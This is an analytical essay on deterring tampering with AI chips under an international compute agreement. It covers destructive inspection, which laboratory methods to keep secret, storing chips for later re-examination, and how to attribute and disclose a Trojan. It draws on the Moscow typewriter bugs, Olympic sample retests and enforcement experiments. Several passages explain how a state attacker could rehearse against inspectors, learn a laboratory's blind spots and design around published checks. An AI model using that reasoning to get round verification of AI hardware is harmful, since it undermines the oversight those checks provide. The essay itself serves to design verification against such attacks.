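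Attackers can reduce their uncertainty before they risk anything by reading published research, which describes the inspection techniques that work and often when they fail. They could learn which substitutions would be hard to see, for instance, from the study that found standard cells with identical via patterns. But publications can also mislead attackers. A laboratory that used passive voltage contrast could have caught an attacker who relied on the early claim that dopant changes were invisible under a microscope.

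A state can also rehearse by tampering with a chip and having its own laboratory inspect it. Suppose the attacker initially thinks the inspectors are equally likely to recognise its Trojan or miss it, and believes that any two good laboratories would agree nine times out of ten. If its own laboratory misses the Trojan, its estimate of *q* falls from 50% to 10%, below a threshold of 20%. Secrecy is therefore likely to work best against attackers with poor laboratories, because they learn less from rehearsing than the most capable states do.

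Finally, an attacker can learn from tampering that drew no response. *Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration* (D'Antoni, Lehrer and colleagues, 2024) models an offender who doesn't know whether an enforcement agency is effective. Each offence brings a gain or a loss and also gives the offender some information about the agency, so an offence that would otherwise be a mistake can be worthwhile for the information.

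Suppose that an attacker with *G* = 1 and *L* = 4 thinks there is a 30% chance that a laboratory catches everything and a 70% chance that it catches nothing. With only one opportunity, the attacker's expected payoff from tampering is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so it complies. With two opportunities, it can tamper once and stop if inspectors catch it. If they don't, it knows that the laboratory catches nothing and can tamper again. The expected payoff of this plan is 2 × 0.7 − 1.2 = 0.2, so it tampers.

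With *k* opportunities, this attacker's threshold is *k*/(*k* + 4), which is 20% for one opportunity, 33% for two, 56% for five and 71% for ten. Inspectors therefore need a better reputation to deter a state throughout a long treaty than to deter it in a single round of inspections.

It is harder for the attacker to learn what the laboratory can detect if it has to start by altering only a few devices. Inspectors who sample 1% of devices will probably miss a single altered one, so if they report nothing, the attacker in this example would lower its estimate of the chance that the laboratory can detect the Trojan only from 30% to 29.8%. If the attacker altered 1,000 devices, the sample would almost certainly include some of them, and silence would be close to proof that the laboratory cannot detect the Trojan. The attacker can therefore learn much about the laboratory only by tampering on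 a scale that a capable one would catch. Even then, inspectors might have found the Trojan and decided not to disclose it yet.

D'Antoni and colleagues also work out what the agency should reveal, and when. If the agency can't observe whether the attacker acted, it should send one message at the start. In the two-opportunity example, under the best rule, a weak agency admits its weakness one time in seven. The attacker hears this admission 10% of the time overall, and then tampers freely. Otherwise, the attacker's estimate that the laboratory is capable rises from 30% to 33%, just enough to make the experiment not worth trying.

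An agency that can observe the offender's behaviour should withhold information and promise to reveal it as a reward for restraint. If the offender is optimistic about avoiding detection, the agency must also reveal something at the start. This strategy works just as well when the agency sees only whether it caught the offender, provided that detection is closely enough linked to offending. A weak laboratory doesn't meet that condition, because it sees the same clean results from an honest Prover as from a dishonest one, so its best choice is probably the single message at the start.

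Under any of these rules, the offender never learns by offending, because it offends only after the agency has admitted that enforcement is weak. As with the parking example, this result assumes that the agency will follow its rule even when that means making an embarrassing admission.

### Keeping devices for later examination

An attacker can test its Trojan beforehand only against instruments that exist now. If inspectors keep some of the sampled devices intact, they can examine them again when better instruments become available. The attacker then has to estimate what laboratories will be able to do in ten years.

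Inspectors can also keep images of the chips they destroy. The new analysis of the Bochum photographs found three swapped cells that the original team had missed, and nobody had to handle the chips again. But stored images can't show what the microscope never recorded, such as a dopant change in a layer that technicians photographed under the wrong settings. Inspectors can run more kinds of tests on intact devices than on images.

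Suppose that an attacker stands to gain *G* = 1 and lose *L* = 4, and estimates the chance of immediate discovery at only 5%. Without later examination, it expects a net gain of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. If there is also a 3% chance in each of the next ten years that a new method exposes the Trojan, a Trojan that the laboratory misses at first has a 26% chance of being discovered later. The attacker would already have had its gain by then, but would still suffer the loss. If the later penalty is as heavy as an immediate one, the attacker expects about −0.25 and complies.

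If the later penalty is only half as heavy, the attacker expects about +0.25 and goes ahead. A lighter penalty seems plausible, since the officials responsible may have retired and other governments may be reluctant to reopen an old dispute. An attacker who expects to win an AI race within two years may not care about discovery in year ten. Later examination is more likely to deter a government that expects to need its reputation for a long time.

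An attacker also has less reason to be reassured by past silence. If a Trojan has gone unreported for three years, the attacker knows only that the laboratory didn't recognise it with the methods of those years, or didn't report it. The evidence is still in storage, and each further operation adds to what a single new technique could expose. A risk-averse state running several operations has most reason to fear this kind of shared risk.

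Storing the chips would mean leaving them, still working, under a rival's partial control for years, and the Prover would want proof that they held no confidential data. Both sides would have to guard the seals throughout, or the Prover could claim that somebody had altered the chips in storage. Storing a chip costs little more than destroying it, though, because the data centre loses it either way.

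### What to publish and what to hold back

Baker and colleagues briefly and tentatively argue for combining openness with secrecy in verification methods in general, not laboratories in particular. If designers publish the technical details, outsiders can look for weaknesses, and both sides have a reason to trust the result. But publication could also help a Prover fool the system, especially if there hasn't been time to fix every weakness. They suggest it may be ideal to vet some details publicly and keep others confidential, so that known and unknown methods can both deter violations.

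Published and hidden checks together might deter an attacker whom neither would deter alone. Suppose the published checks have a 50% chance of catching a large attack, and the attacker thinks there is a separate 50% chance that some hidden check would catch it. Together they give a *q* of 75%, which would deter an attacker with a threshold of 70%.

This calculation fails if the attacker can design its Trojan to pass the published checks, leaving only the hidden 50%. Inspectors should therefore publish the parts that still work when the attacker knows about them. The sampling rate and the procedure for drawing serial numbers are good candidates, because knowing that a draw is random doesn't help anybody predict it. Inspectors could also publish a successful blind test, which would help rule out the possibility that the laboratory recognises nothing.

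Details that an attacker could design around are better kept secret. These might include which chips get extra imaging, which layers technicians photograph at high magnification, and which specimens go into storage. The Prover doesn't need to know any of this to confirm that the inspectors took the right chips and kept them sealed.

Some of the options Baker and colleagues discuss for analysing a Prover's computing records would also make rehearsal harder. Fixed software tests require their designers to anticipate every trick, and a Prover with a copy could practise against them. Human auditors can invent new tests as they go, although their intermediate findings might leak confidential information. If AI auditors become reliable enough, they could also invent tests, and their memories could be wiped afterwards. Laboratory tests would also be harder to rehearse against if analysts could choose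 extra measurements after seeing the first images.

Secrecy also lets inspectors bluff by claiming to have hidden checks that don't exist. An attacker can't at first tell these from real ones, and bluffing costs much less than buying equipment such as a microscope. But one defector from the laboratory could expose the bluff, and after that only the published checks would deter attackers.

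## Evidence from hardware espionage, doping tests and enforcement experiments

No published study appears to measure whether destructive inspection deters hardware tampering. Researchers would have to compare how often attackers tamper when they expect inspection and when they don't, but intelligence services don't publish their attempts, and abandoned attempts leave no trace in the hardware. The nearest evidence comes from exposed spying operations, sports authorities' retests of old urine samples, and experiments on how people behave when enforcement is uncertain.

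### Bugged typewriters in Moscow

The closest historical case is GUNMAN, a project in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) removed electronic equipment from the US embassy in Moscow in 1984, examined it in the United States and found Soviet bugs inside typewriters. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), written for the NSA's own history centre, is based mostly on the agency's records and interviews with participants.

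The project began with a tip from a friendly country, which had found a Soviet bug in its own embassy. NSA analysts examined the bug in August 1983 and concluded that normally only the best-trained technicians would find one like it by taking equipment apart. In February 1984, President Reagan approved a plan to replace the US embassy's equipment. That spring the NSA shipped in about ten tons of new equipment, which the ambassador described to his staff as an upgrade. The old equipment went to the NSA's headquarters, where technicians could examine it more thoroughly than in the embassy and without Soviet interference.

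About 25 people took part in the search, comparing X-rays of each item with known standards. On the evening of 23 July, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits hidden in a metal bar along its length. The next morning, engineers argued about whether it was a bug, since some typewriters had memory that could explain the extra circuits. The technician later said he had been lucky and could easily have missed it after looking at so many X-rays.

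Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment contained bugs. This laboratory discovery made on-site inspection much more effective, because the NSA could then teach other agencies what to look for. Inspectors in the field found seven more bugged typewriters in the embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate.

The embassy used about 250 typewriters of this kind, so roughly one in 20 had a bug. Inspectors who took ten at random would have had a 42% chance of picking at least one bugged machine, well above the 20% threshold in the running example. But they would also have had to recognise the bug, and an earlier inspection had failed to do so. In 1978, inspectors found an unexplained antenna in the embassy's chimney, and a technician examined typewriters but X-rayed only the motor, switch and starting capacitor, because he assumed that a bug would draw its power there.

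Maneki explains that the bugs of that time ran on batteries, although she also dates the first mains-powered one to November 1977. Examining more typewriters in the same way would not have exposed the battery-powered bugs. This is the case where a laboratory recognises every copy of a Trojan or none. The later switch to mains power probably helped the NSA, since it required the modified power switch that the technician noticed.

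The first bugged typewriter had arrived in October 1976, so the operation went unnoticed for almost eight years. Soviet engineers had designed the bugs to evade American inspectors. To the naked eye, the metal bar looked like a single solid piece. The bugs sent their data in very short bursts, in the same frequency band as Soviet television, and operators could switch them off by remote control when an inspection team was in the area. The bugs also filtered out the signals that one type of American detector searched for, which suggests that the designers knew what equipment the inspectors used.

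The prospect of inspection therefore changed how the Soviets tampered but did not stop the tampering. They built five versions of the bug and delivered more bugged typewriters in February 1982 and January 1984. That resembles the attacker who tampers once, gets no response and carries on. However, the case is on record because the Soviets went ahead, so we can't use it to estimate how many other operations the same inspections discouraged.

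Many of the NSA's specialists expected to find bugs in cipher machines, which protect secret messages, but the Soviet side had chosen typewriters. It may simply have preferred a machine that handled the text before anyone encrypted it, or closer guarding may have made cipher machines seem too risky. A treaty inspectorate that examined only AI chips could similarly push an attacker towards power supplies or network equipment.

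Soviet embassies already barred their staff from using electric typewriters for classified work, and they transported the manual ones used for it in diplomatic bags. The State Department did not act on these and other clues. A rival's precautions with its own equipment may show which attacks it considers practical, and inspectors could use those precautions to decide what to sample.

The NSA also tried to protect the replacement equipment. Before shipping it, technicians X-rayed and dismantled every item and recorded any oddities for later comparison. They packed equipment in plastic bags that they believed the Soviet Union could not copy, fastened the wrapping with microscopically marked staples, and put sensors in the trailers to record when anyone opened the doors. As far as the NSA knows, nobody interfered with any of it. The precautions may have deterred Soviet agents, but the agents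 may also not have known that the shipment was unusual, or may have had too little time to tamper with it.

GUNMAN suggests that determined inspectors can find hidden implants, but AI chips would be harder to inspect. An X-ray could reveal the bug because it added components to a typewriter, whereas a Trojan may be a few altered transistors among billions. The NSA was also examining American property, so it didn't need the attacker's consent or have to prove its findings to a suspicious Prover.

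Even after the discovery, nobody could work out how much the Soviets had gained. The FBI tried to trace where the typewriters had been and who had used them, but the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years. Without an estimate of the gain *G*, we cannot say what catch probability would have deterred the operation.

### Intercepted equipment and a disputed report

In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from 2010 that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. It described how staff intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment, installed surveillance devices and sent the packages on to their targets. *SoK*, a review by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, describes a leaked NSA catalogue of implants for such operations. Some implants attach to the connectors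 that engineers use for debugging, and others fit inside network sockets or USB plugs.

These attacks modify the board or a cable, not the chips. Harrison and colleagues estimate that the features an attacker must alter on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip. Inspectors with a trusted board for comparison might find such implants with a camera or an X-ray machine, without delayering anything. Random sampling would still be weak against these attacks, because an agency that intercepts one customer's router alters only one device.

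The leaked documents are good evidence that a capable state tampers with hardware in transit, but they contain much less evidence about deterrence. Few buyers dismantle a sample of new routers, so the NSA probably faced a low risk of discovery, and nobody knows whether a higher risk would have deterred it. The lack of publicly confirmed Trojans inside chips does not mean that inspection deters them either, because an agency has little reason to alter a chip if an easier attack on the board would work.

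In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server boards made by the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached major US companies and intelligence agencies. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, so the report remains unconfirmed.

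Harrison, who works for Bloomberg's parent company, and colleagues find that the Bloomberg article gives too little technical detail for anyone to analyse the alleged implant. At least 13 papers on detecting tampering nevertheless cite the article as a motivation. The security researcher Trammell Hudson built a prototype of a similar attack, which changed a server's low-level software as the server loaded it. The prototype shows that such an attack is possible, but not that anyone carried it out. The affair therefore provides no evidence about whether inspection deters tampering.

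The same review describes attackers who apparently gave up, though not because of inspection. Hobbyists broke into Microsoft's first two generations of Xbox console by adding small chips to the boards. When Microsoft closed one weakness, they looked for another, and once drilled into a chip's package to cut a wire. For the third generation, Microsoft's engineers designed the main chip to treat everything else on the board as untrusted. They judged that attacking the chip itself would cost more than several video games, and Harrison and colleagues knew of no successful add-on chip for that console. Raising the cost *c* seems to have been enough to deter people who wanted free games, but a state would be willing to pay far more.

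### Retesting old Olympic samples

Sport provides the largest body of evidence on keeping specimens for later examination. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored athletes' samples since the 2004 Athens Games. Officials could retest samples from 2008 and 2012 for eight years, and can retest newer ones for ten. An athlete considering doping therefore has to worry about tests that don't exist yet, much like an attacker whose altered chip goes into storage.

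Retesting has exposed many violations. For Beijing 2008, the IOC (2017) selected 1,053 samples and recorded 65 cases. For London 2012, the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports 73 violations from 2,727 samples, after which the IOC withdrew 31 medals. Most of the London cases involved steroids that a newer test detected. About 6% of the retested Beijing samples and 3% of the London ones led to violations, but officials targeted high-risk sports, countries and athletes, so these figures don't measure how common doping was.

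Waiting for better tests led to many more doping cases. Retests of the Beijing samples produced five in 2009 and 60 in 2016. Each test also uses up some of the urine, so the IOC preferred to hold samples back until a new method was available, unless it had a good reason to test sooner. Inspectors with a store of suspect chips would face the same choice, since they can delayer each chip only once.

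The later tests also revealed that athletes had taken the earlier ones seriously enough to time their doping around them. According to *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, lifters had stopped taking steroids early enough before the 2008 and 2012 Games to pass the tests known at the time. Scientists then found traces that stay in the body longer, which doubled the detection period for some of the drugs. Retests caught 34 weightlifting medallists.

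The weightlifting study expresses the hope that its findings will deter others, but does not measure whether they do. The testing agency calls retesting an additional layer of deterrence but gives no evidence that it changes behaviour. The London athletes competed after the IOC had started storing samples, and after a Beijing champion had lost his gold medal because of the 2009 retests. The threat of retesting did not prevent the 73 violations, although it may have prevented an unknown number of others.

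At least seven athletes appear on both the Beijing and the London lists. Retests did not expose the doping in their Beijing samples until 2016, so they had gone to London with an apparently clean result from Beijing. Similarly, an attacker whose Trojan has survived one round of inspections might be wrong to feel safe.

Retests of samples from Rio 2016 have produced far fewer cases. The International Testing Agency (2026) counted ten positive findings by January 2026, when the programme was nearly complete, and announced one more in March. The newer steroid test was already in use at the Rio laboratory during the Games (International Testing Agency, 2023), so the laboratory could have caught athletes in 2016 whom only a retest would have caught four years earlier. Better testing during the Games, rather than deterrence, may therefore explain the fall.

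Being caught doesn't always deter athletes from doping again either. The Associated Press's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* (2026) reports that one of the Rio medallists had also tested positive before London 2012, and again at the 2017 world championships.

Retesting deters less than officials hope, perhaps partly because the punishment can come years later. In September 2026, an arbitration panel disqualified a wrestler's Rio results because of a sample he had given in August 2016, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*. He had kept his 15th-place finish for ten years. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime*, a study of German cyclists and track and field athletes, cites research in which athletes judged later retesting to be only half as strong a deterrent as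 being caught soon after giving the sample.

That discount comes from what athletes said, not how they behaved. But in the earlier example of stored chips, halving the later penalty was enough to make the attacker go ahead.

*The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*, a 2025 simulation, separates the effect of storage length from that of the number of retests. Simulated athletes doped less when officials kept samples for longer, while retesting more samples mainly increased the number caught. This suggests that an inspectorate could deter more tampering by storing chips for longer than by opening more of them. But the simulated athletes follow programmed rules, so the result depends on how well those rules describe real athletes.

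Doping authorities can't test enough to catch everyone, so they depend on deterrence, as chip inspectors would for the same reason. *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport*, from 2024, cites a suggestion that uncovering every case would take 16 to 50 tests per athlete each year. It also cites an estimate that athletes must think punishment at least 30% likely before the threat deters them. If 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 were altered, inspectors would have a 30% chance of finding at least one by destroying about 36 chosen at random, provided the laboratory recognised every altered chip. But a state's threshold could be much higher or lower than an athlete's.

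### Experiments on uncertain enforcement

None of these cases isolates the effect of uncertainty, because spies and athletes were not randomly assigned to different inspection rules. *Deterrence, Expected Cost, Uncertainty and Voting* (DeAngelo and Charness, 2012) comes closer to such a test. It reports a laboratory experiment in which volunteers decided whether to "speed" and risk a fine. Participants committed considerably fewer violations when the expected cost of speeding was higher, and also fewer when they were unsure which enforcement regime applied.

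A risk-neutral person would respond to the first change but not the second, so the result supports the idea that secrecy can deter on its own. However, the volunteers faced much simpler uncertainty than an attacker would. They knew what kind of game they were playing and could lose only small sums. They didn't have to wonder whether the police had an unpublished way to detect speeding, or whether a rival had already got ahead by speeding.

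In *On Ambiguity in Perceptions of Risk* (2011), Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues studied how offenders outside the laboratory perceive the risk of arrest. They found signs that, for some offences, ambiguity about the risk can strengthen deterrence beyond the effect of the perceived risk itself. This is closer to the attacker's problem, since real offenders have to estimate the risk themselves. But the researchers did not assign ambiguity at random, and offenders who are unsure of their chances of arrest may differ from others in other ways that affect how much crime they commit.

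Tax authorities have run larger experiments with real money. *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) compared Minnesota taxpayers who received a letter warning that the state would closely examine their next returns with others who got no letter. People with low and middle incomes paid more tax on average after the warning, especially if they had income that was easy to hide. People with high incomes reported owing less than the comparison group.

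One explanation is that wealthy taxpayers, who often employ professional advisers, treat an audit as the start of a negotiation and report a low figure to begin with. If so, a warning that makes ordinary taxpayers comply can lead well-advised ones to prepare to dispute the audit. The Soviet engineers responded similarly when they built filters against American detectors.

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Some received a letter saying they would certainly be audited, some received one giving a 50% chance, and some received no letter. The letters increased reported income, and the letter promising a certain audit increased it more. This is fairly strong evidence that people respond to a higher stated risk of inspection, at least when they trust the authority to carry it out.

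The Danish audits also found almost no cheating on income that employers or banks had separately reported to the government. Most evasion involved self-reported income. For AI hardware, independent records such as factory chip numbers might prevent more cheating than the threat of dismantling chips, at least for violations that would show up in those records. A Trojan in a correctly registered chip is more like self-reported income, because the records would not reveal it.

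The two tax experiments provide little evidence about keeping a laboratory's abilities secret, because the letters made audits seem more likely and both groups of taxpayers already knew roughly what an auditor does. The experiments are better evidence for announcing a high sampling rate.

### From individuals to intelligence services

Athletes, drivers and taxpayers usually bear the penalty themselves, whereas an intelligence service may leave the rest of its government to deal with the scandal. A large service can also spend years on evasion. The Soviets replaced one generation of typewriter bug with another over more than seven years, and designed them around the equipment American inspectors carried. A state with its own chip laboratory can also rehearse an inspection, which a taxpayer can't easily do with an audit. Ambiguity that deters volunteers in an hour-long experiment may therefore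 stop deterring a state during a programme that lasts a decade.

State-backed doping is probably the best link between the two kinds of attacker. Russia accounted for 21 of the 73 London violations, and investigations uncovered systematic manipulation of its anti-doping system. Richard McLaren, who investigated for the World Anti-Doping Agency, concluded in 2016 that the Russian security service had found a way to open supposedly tamper-proof sample bottles. Officials used this method at the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi to replace athletes' urine with clean samples. Unlike an individual athlete, who has to stop doping in time to pass the test, a state can attack the test itself. Seals, joint custody and storage outside the Prover's control would therefore matter even more for chips than the public evidence on deterrence suggests.

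States may also be easier to deter in some respects. Many crimes are impulsive, whereas an operation to alter thousands of chips needs planning, money and approval from several people, any of whom could object to the risk. A government may lose much more than an athlete does if its rivals respond by abandoning an agreement. The experiments support the general claim that a higher perceived risk of being caught reduces cheating, but they can't provide a value of *q\** for a security service.

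Researchers could get somewhat more realistic evidence by running a trial with professional hardware attackers. Each team would receive chips and a budget, and could either try to win a prize for undetected tampering or return the chips unaltered for a smaller payment. The organisers would vary the sampling rate and how much each team knew about the laboratory. They would also record which teams chose not to tamper, since deterred attempts are missing from every espionage case. The trial would still not reproduce the fear of losing an AI race, because the teams would be competing for money.

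## What happens after inspectors find something

If organisers caught a team of hired attackers in such a trial, the team would lose only its prize. A state whose tampering is discovered may likewise lose only the advantage it sought, unless somebody identifies it as the culprit and penalises it.

The original threshold assumes that the attacker always suffers the loss *L* when inspectors find its Trojan. Suppose instead that a finding always ends the attacker's gain *G*, but leads to the penalty only with the attribution probability *a*. The attacker can then expect (1 − *q*)*G* − *qaL* from tampering, and the threshold becomes

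*q\** = *G* / (*G* + *aL*).

An attacker that keeps its gain even when caught has a threshold of *G*/(*aL*). The table uses *G* = 1 and *L* = 4.

| Attribution probability (*a*) | *q\** if a finding ends the gain | *q\** if the attacker keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 71% | no chance of being caught is enough |

Arms control scholars raised this problem before most of the treaties were signed. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter a state from a violation unless the state fears consequences that outweigh its gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, compared a later version of the argument with four decades of experience.

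Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which return the injured country to where it would have been without the treaty, from punitive ones, which go further. If the injured country only restores its position, the cheat can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". This is the case where *a* = 0 in the formula, and the incentive to cheat disappears only if detection is certain. A state that responded to a Trojan only by dropping its own limits on AI training would be taking a restorative measure.

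Punishment also burdens the country that imposes it. Iklé thought that country would have to spend more on defence and risk faster military competition, and might decide that other policies mattered more. Countries that the cheating doesn't threaten may not help. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions played an important part in changing North Korea's decisions in the 1990s.

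The attribution probability, *a*, therefore depends on political will as well as evidence. If the Verifier has a 70% chance of identifying the culprit and a 50% chance of then acting, *a* is 0.35 and the threshold is 42%.

### Telling tampering from ordinary faults

The laboratory has to establish that a mismatch is tampering before anyone can assign blame. Analysts can dismiss many of the false alarms that imaging software raises, but some differences between a chip and its reference design are real and innocent. A stray particle may have broken a wire during manufacture, or the designer may have corrected a mistake after giving inspectors the layout file and forgotten to tell them.

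Finding the same mismatch in a second chip makes a random defect unlikely, but doesn't rule out an undocumented design correction, because a correction would appear in every chip made after a certain date. Analysts then have to work out what the changed circuit does. The designer could show them dated records of the correction, but those are weak evidence if the designer is a suspect.

Even a fairly accurate laboratory can raise mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 inspections involve tampering, and the laboratory raises an alarm in 80% of those and in 5% of the rest. It will raise 16 true alarms and 49 false ones, so about three in four alarms are false. Successful deterrence makes each alarm less likely to be true. If it reduces tampering to one inspection in 1,000, about 98% of alarms are false.

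If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would confirm about 13 of the 16 true alarms and two or three of the false ones. About 84% of confirmed alarms would then be real, but the chance of catching tampering would fall from 80% to 64%. The errors might not be independent, because studying the same images twice could repeat the same mistake, and an undocumented correction would show up in both tests.

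Remote monitoring has a similar problem. Harack and colleagues point out that a lost connection to a chip is not reliable evidence of tampering, because chips often break down. They would combine it with other information, such as networking and power data.

### Working out who did it

After inspectors confirm a Trojan, they still have at least four suspects: the designer, the factory, the shipper and the data centre operator. If all four are equally likely and the Verifier punishes one at random, *a* is 0.25 and the threshold is 50%. If the Verifier refuses to punish anyone on such weak evidence, *a* is zero.

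Inspectors can narrow down who made a change by looking at which chips have it. A change in every chip from a production run points to the designer or the factory, and comparing the chips with the designer's file may show which. A change in only a few chips at one site suggests the shipper or operator, although a bribed factory worker could also have picked out those chips. If inspectors kept chips they took at the factory, and those are clean while every chip in the data centre is altered, somebody probably altered or swapped the data centre's chips after they left the factory.

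A treaty could make operators responsible for whatever inspectors find in their racks, no matter who put it there. This would give operators a strong reason to check their suppliers, but an outside state could plant a Trojan to get an operator punished.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this kind of problem with cyberattacks in mind. Several potential attackers face one defender, who has imperfect evidence of whether an attack occurred and who was behind it. The defender gains by retaliating against the right attacker and loses by retaliating against the wrong one.

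In their model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, which encourages the others to attack too. American authorities concluded that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a likely suspect because of its earlier operations. A supplier might similarly feel safer tampering with chips bound for a Prover with a record of cheating.

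Wrong accusations can be dangerous. In 1998, the US Department of Defense found intrusions into military computers that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and at first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before investigators traced the attacks to three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Baliga and colleagues find that deterrence is stronger when the defender has fewer false alarms, or when it misses attacks it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if their source is hard to identify, and seeking too much certainty can weaken it too.

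A simplified example shows how a test that can prove guilt can weaken deterrence. Suppose that Trojans of a certain kind come from the operator 75% of the time and from a supplier otherwise, and that the Verifier punishes the operator whenever it is at least 70% sure of the operator's guilt. Without further evidence, the Verifier is 75% sure, so it always punishes an operator caught with its own Trojan. The laboratory then develops a test that proves the operator's guilt in 40% of the cases where it is guilty. When the test doesn't prove guilt, the Verifier is only 64% sure and does nothing. A guilty operator that is caught is now punished only 40% of the time, and its threshold rises from 20% to 38%.

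The Verifier could prevent this by committing in advance to its old standard, though it would sometimes punish an innocent operator. Baliga and colleagues find that such a commitment improves deterrence, but that after especially ambiguous evidence, the best policy may be to retaliate less than the defender otherwise would.

### Evidence that survives the laboratory

Delayering a chip destroys much of the evidence as technicians collect it. The accused state may claim that the laboratory forged the images or altered the chip itself with an ion beam. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* records workshop participants asking how anyone could verify a laboratory's conclusion after the analysis, and whether technicians could stop halfway and use what is left of the chip to support an accusation.

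Technicians would have to compare each layer with the reference design before removing it, so that they could stop when they found a problem. This would slow the work considerably, but it would let them leave a suspicious layer in place for others to photograph. The layers above it would survive only as images, so the Prover's representatives should receive copies as the microscope produces them. A representative who has watched the chip from the rack to the microscope can't easily claim later that the images are forged.

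Witnesses would also learn how the laboratory works. To protect its secret methods, an agency could let witnesses watch only published methods and use the secret ones on other specimens. However, evidence from the secret methods would remain open to challenge.

A chip can't be divided into two testable samples as an athlete's urine can, so the nearest equivalent is to take several chips from the same batch, open one and seal the rest. If the factory altered the whole batch, a third laboratory can find the same Trojan in a sealed chip. If somebody altered only 1% of the chips, a third laboratory that opens 100 others has a 37% chance of finding no altered ones, and the Prover would present that as proof of innocence. The third laboratory should therefore also examine the remains of the suspect chip.

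If analysts can work out what activates the Trojan, they could look for more evidence by sending the same signal to the chips still running in the data centre and watching how they respond. Finding the Trojan in chips that never left the Prover's building would be strong evidence against the accusation that the inspectors planted it. Both sides would have to seal the racks as soon as the laboratory reported the Trojan, because the Prover would otherwise have time to replace the chips.

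Workshop participants also worried about lazy or dishonest laboratories. The manufacturer could commit to a secret list of deliberately altered chips, slip them into the sample, and reveal the list once the results were in. A laboratory that missed them would lose credibility. But participants didn't know what to do when a laboratory flagged a chip that wasn't on the list, since that could be a real discovery or a false accusation. Asking a manufacturer to produce altered chips also creates new opportunities for tampering. Participants suggested analysing chips in public, much as officials recount votes. This would reassure outsiders but expose the designer's secrets.

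### When an agency keeps a finding to itself

An intelligence agency may stay silent even when it is sure of its evidence, because it fears exposing its methods. Carnegie and Carson's *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) studies this problem in nuclear intelligence. Their draft book chapter, *Secrets in Global Governance*, describes it as a tradeoff between the benefit of incriminating the violator and the harm done when others adapt to what they learn.

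In 1978, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Officials recognised that publicity would help other countries prevent and punish the programme, but they withheld the information. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, by contrast, the US government published its evidence of Soviet missiles. This put pressure on the Soviet Union, but the CIA concluded in 1963 that the disclosures had damaged its ability to collect intelligence.

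An attacker that expects the agency to stay silent has little reason to fear a penalty. If the agency acts on only half of its findings, *a* can't exceed 0.5, and the threshold in the running example is at least 33%. The agency may quietly remove or work around the Trojan, which limits the damage, but other potential attackers learn nothing from that.

Agencies may also keep quiet about violations to protect the agreement. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken international rules, because governments learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by it. They find that enforcers who understand this publicise violations selectively. A Verifier could reasonably worry that news of one Trojan would lead other states to tamper as a hedge.

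An international body that can keep secrets can reduce the dilemma, because the agency could show it the evidence confidentially and the body could act without publishing the details. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that such sharing is risky for both intelligence agencies and verification organisations, but considers it critical to effective verification. For chips, the body would need staff the agency trusts, and would have to prevent the accused state's nationals from seeing the evidence.

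However, confidential evidence may not persuade other governments. Roberts recalls the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The accusation failed to convince many allies, some of whom concluded they couldn't trust American evidence. Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to join in punishing the accused.

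A laboratory can disclose a Trojan in a chip without revealing the secret technique that found it, which isn't possible with an intercepted phone call. Once the laboratory knows where the Trojan is, it can photograph the same spot on a second altered chip with a published method and disclose only those images. Carnegie and Carson consider removing sensitive details a poor solution in general, but here the agency would be producing new evidence. Because this requires a second altered chip, it works against large-scale cheating but not against a spy who altered only one.

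### Agreeing on the response in advance

States could agree before the first inspection on how to investigate an anomaly, so that nobody has to improvise during a crisis. Trials on hardware that has not been tampered with would show which faults commonly cause false alarms. After finding an anomaly, inspectors would take increasingly intrusive steps until they identified either a technical error or deliberate tampering.

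Baker and colleagues list five possible responses to ambiguous findings, roughly from mildest to most severe. The second column applies them to a suspect chip.

| Response | What it could mean for a suspect chip |
|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The Prover explains the mismatch and supplies design records |
| Focused investigation | Inspectors take more chips from the same batch or part of the building |
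| More intrusive verification | Inspectors see design files or computer code that are normally confidential |
| Precautionary pause | The operator switches off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation |
| Partial penalty | The other parties impose part of the full penalty, or impose it with some probability |

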